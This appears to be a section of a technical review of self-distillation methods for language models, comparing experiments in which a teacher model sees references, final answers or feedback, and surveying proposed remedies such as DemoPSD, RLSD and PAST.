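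Changing the student's training responses had a larger effect than changing the reference. When the student wrote long responses with reasoning on, training with the same references lowered performance instead of raising it in both model families. Teacher and student now used the same mode, so they initially differed only in the teacher's access to the reference. This drop is therefore better evidence of harm from privileged information than the small differences in the table. However, only the first 1,024 tokens of each response counted towards the training loss, so the students also trained on a smaller part of each solution.

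One proposed explanation is that a teacher with the answer does not need to write "wait" or "check", so the student learns to stop reconsidering. Zhang and colleagues found that references did lower the probability of such words, both where training helped and where it hurt. Removing those words from the loss barely changed how often students wrote them and did not raise accuracy.

### Feedback in place of the answer

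Instead of the answer, a teacher can receive feedback on the student's response. Zuin and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice chemistry questions and on arithmetic in base nine, where 12 − 4 = 7. Either GPT-5 mini or the student model wrote the feedback. The model writing it was given the response and the reference, and had to identify the main error and suggest a correction without giving the final answer.

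They also varied how fast the teacher changed. After each update, the teacher's weights either stayed fixed or moved between 2% and 25% of the way towards the student's. On chemistry, a fixed teacher worked best with both kinds of feedback, and the fastest-moving teacher left the student less accurate than before training. With a full reference, the teacher's speed hardly mattered. On base-nine arithmetic, the student's own feedback worked best when the teacher moved 5% of the way, while a full reference worked best at 25%. The feedback changed along with the student's errors, which may explain why it worked better with a slower teacher.

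Most of these experiments used the forward KL divergence, which trains the student to cover everything to which the teacher assigns high probability. The reverse version lets the student concentrate on the parts of this that are already likely under its own distribution. On chemistry with the student's own feedback, switching from reverse to forward raised the gain to that of the best ordinary fine-tuning on the reference responses, without lowering general abilities. With GPT-5 mini's feedback, the same switch lowered both chemistry accuracy and general abilities. On base-nine arithmetic, it added a few points but lowered scores on the general tests by about two.

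A student can therefore learn as much from feedback as from full references, at least on one task. But the feedback writer had seen the reference, so the feedback was answer-conditioned, and on a multiple-choice question an exact correction can identify the right option. Feedback also depends on a writer that understands the task. GPT-5 mini struggled to accept the base-nine convention even when given the reference, and preliminary runs gained so little that Zuin and colleagues stopped.

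Showing the teacher only the final answer worked on chemistry, although less well than showing it a full reference, but did not teach the student the method for base-nine arithmetic. With a full reference and a teacher that moved 5% of the way, 89% of the trained student's classifiable calculations were in base nine. With only the final answer, the share never exceeded 3%, because the teacher had to write the calculations itself and kept using base ten. These runs trained on the teacher's text, whereas the feedback runs used the student's responses, so their results are not directly comparable.

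### Why the damage may be smaller than in fine-tuning

A reference changed Qwen's accuracy by about a point in most of the control study, while fine-tuning on answer-conditioned solutions produced a 16.2-point penalty. The two experiments used different models, data and tests, and the explanations below are conjecture.

The training objective may matter most. Fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in a finished solution, including an opening such as "The answer should be $75." Self-distillation compares the token probabilities with and without the reference at each position. The update has no effect where the reference leaves the probabilities unchanged, and updates partly cancel where different references disagree. Zhang and colleagues also capped how much each possible token could contribute to the loss and trained for only 100 steps.

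The student also writes the text, so the teacher can't insert an early answer into it. But the teacher can still make an early answer more likely, and the student may then start to write one, as happened with the phrase "reference solution". Having the student write the text is therefore probably only a partial safeguard. When Zuin and colleagues let the teacher write the responses with the full reference in view, it made little difference on ordinary tasks and raised accuracy by a median of 8 points on tasks that contradicted the model's habits. Text written with the answer in view is evidently not harmful under every objective, although neither of their two main models was a specialised reasoning model.

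The instruction to the teacher may help too. Self-distillation prompts typically ask the teacher for its own solution, which is closer to the milder instructions in the fine-tuning experiment than to a request to reason towards the answer. But the losses with long reasoning responses suggest that none of these protections is complete. A direct test would train the same model on the same problems and change only the author, the objective or the instruction.

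### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is to show the teacher less of the solution. Robert and Qader report that one method, AR-OPD, shows the teacher the first half of a solution, then moves its output only 60% of the way toward what it would be with the full solution. This reduced shortcuts by more than 20%. Another method, ATESD, adjusts how much of the solution the teacher sees according to the student's progress, and it raised the scores of three Qwen3 models by 0.95 to 2.33 points.

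Li and colleagues keep the full reference in DemoPSD but follow the teacher less where it disagrees with the student. The new target for each token is proportional to

(teacher's probability)^(1 − *α*) × (student's probability)^*α*,

where *α* rises with the disagreement, up to a limit. In the earlier example, the teacher gave "25" a probability of 90% and the student gave it 20%. If *α* is 0.5, the target is 60%. DemoPSD improved accuracy on science questions by up to 4.2% and kept the student's word choices more varied than SDPO did. The rule has an obvious cost, though. Teacher and student also disagree where the student has made a mistake, so the method weakens some of the corrections that the student most needs.

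Yang and colleagues instead use the answer key to determine whether to encourage or discourage a response, and the teacher only to determine how much each token counts. A teacher that sees the answer therefore can't turn a penalty into a reward. Their method, RLSD, averaged 56.2% over the five benchmarks, 2.3 points above GRPO. At the start of training, the teacher can change a token's weight by at most 10%, and after 50 of the 200 steps it has no influence. The gain is surprisingly large for such a small, brief adjustment, so it needs replication.

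In PAST, Feng and colleagues train the teacher as well as the student, to make the teacher's advice easier for the student to adopt. When the student's response is right, they train the teacher to keep the student's probabilities. When it is wrong, they reward the teacher for reaching the right answer and penalise it for moving far from the student. Over three competition tests, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 48.4% with PAST, 42.8% with OPSD and 38.6% before training. Showing the teacher the student's full response without training the teacher added only 0.6 points to OPSD's result, and training the teacher without showing it that response added 0.1. In a single run on the larger Qwen3-4B, PAST's gain was only 0.8 points.
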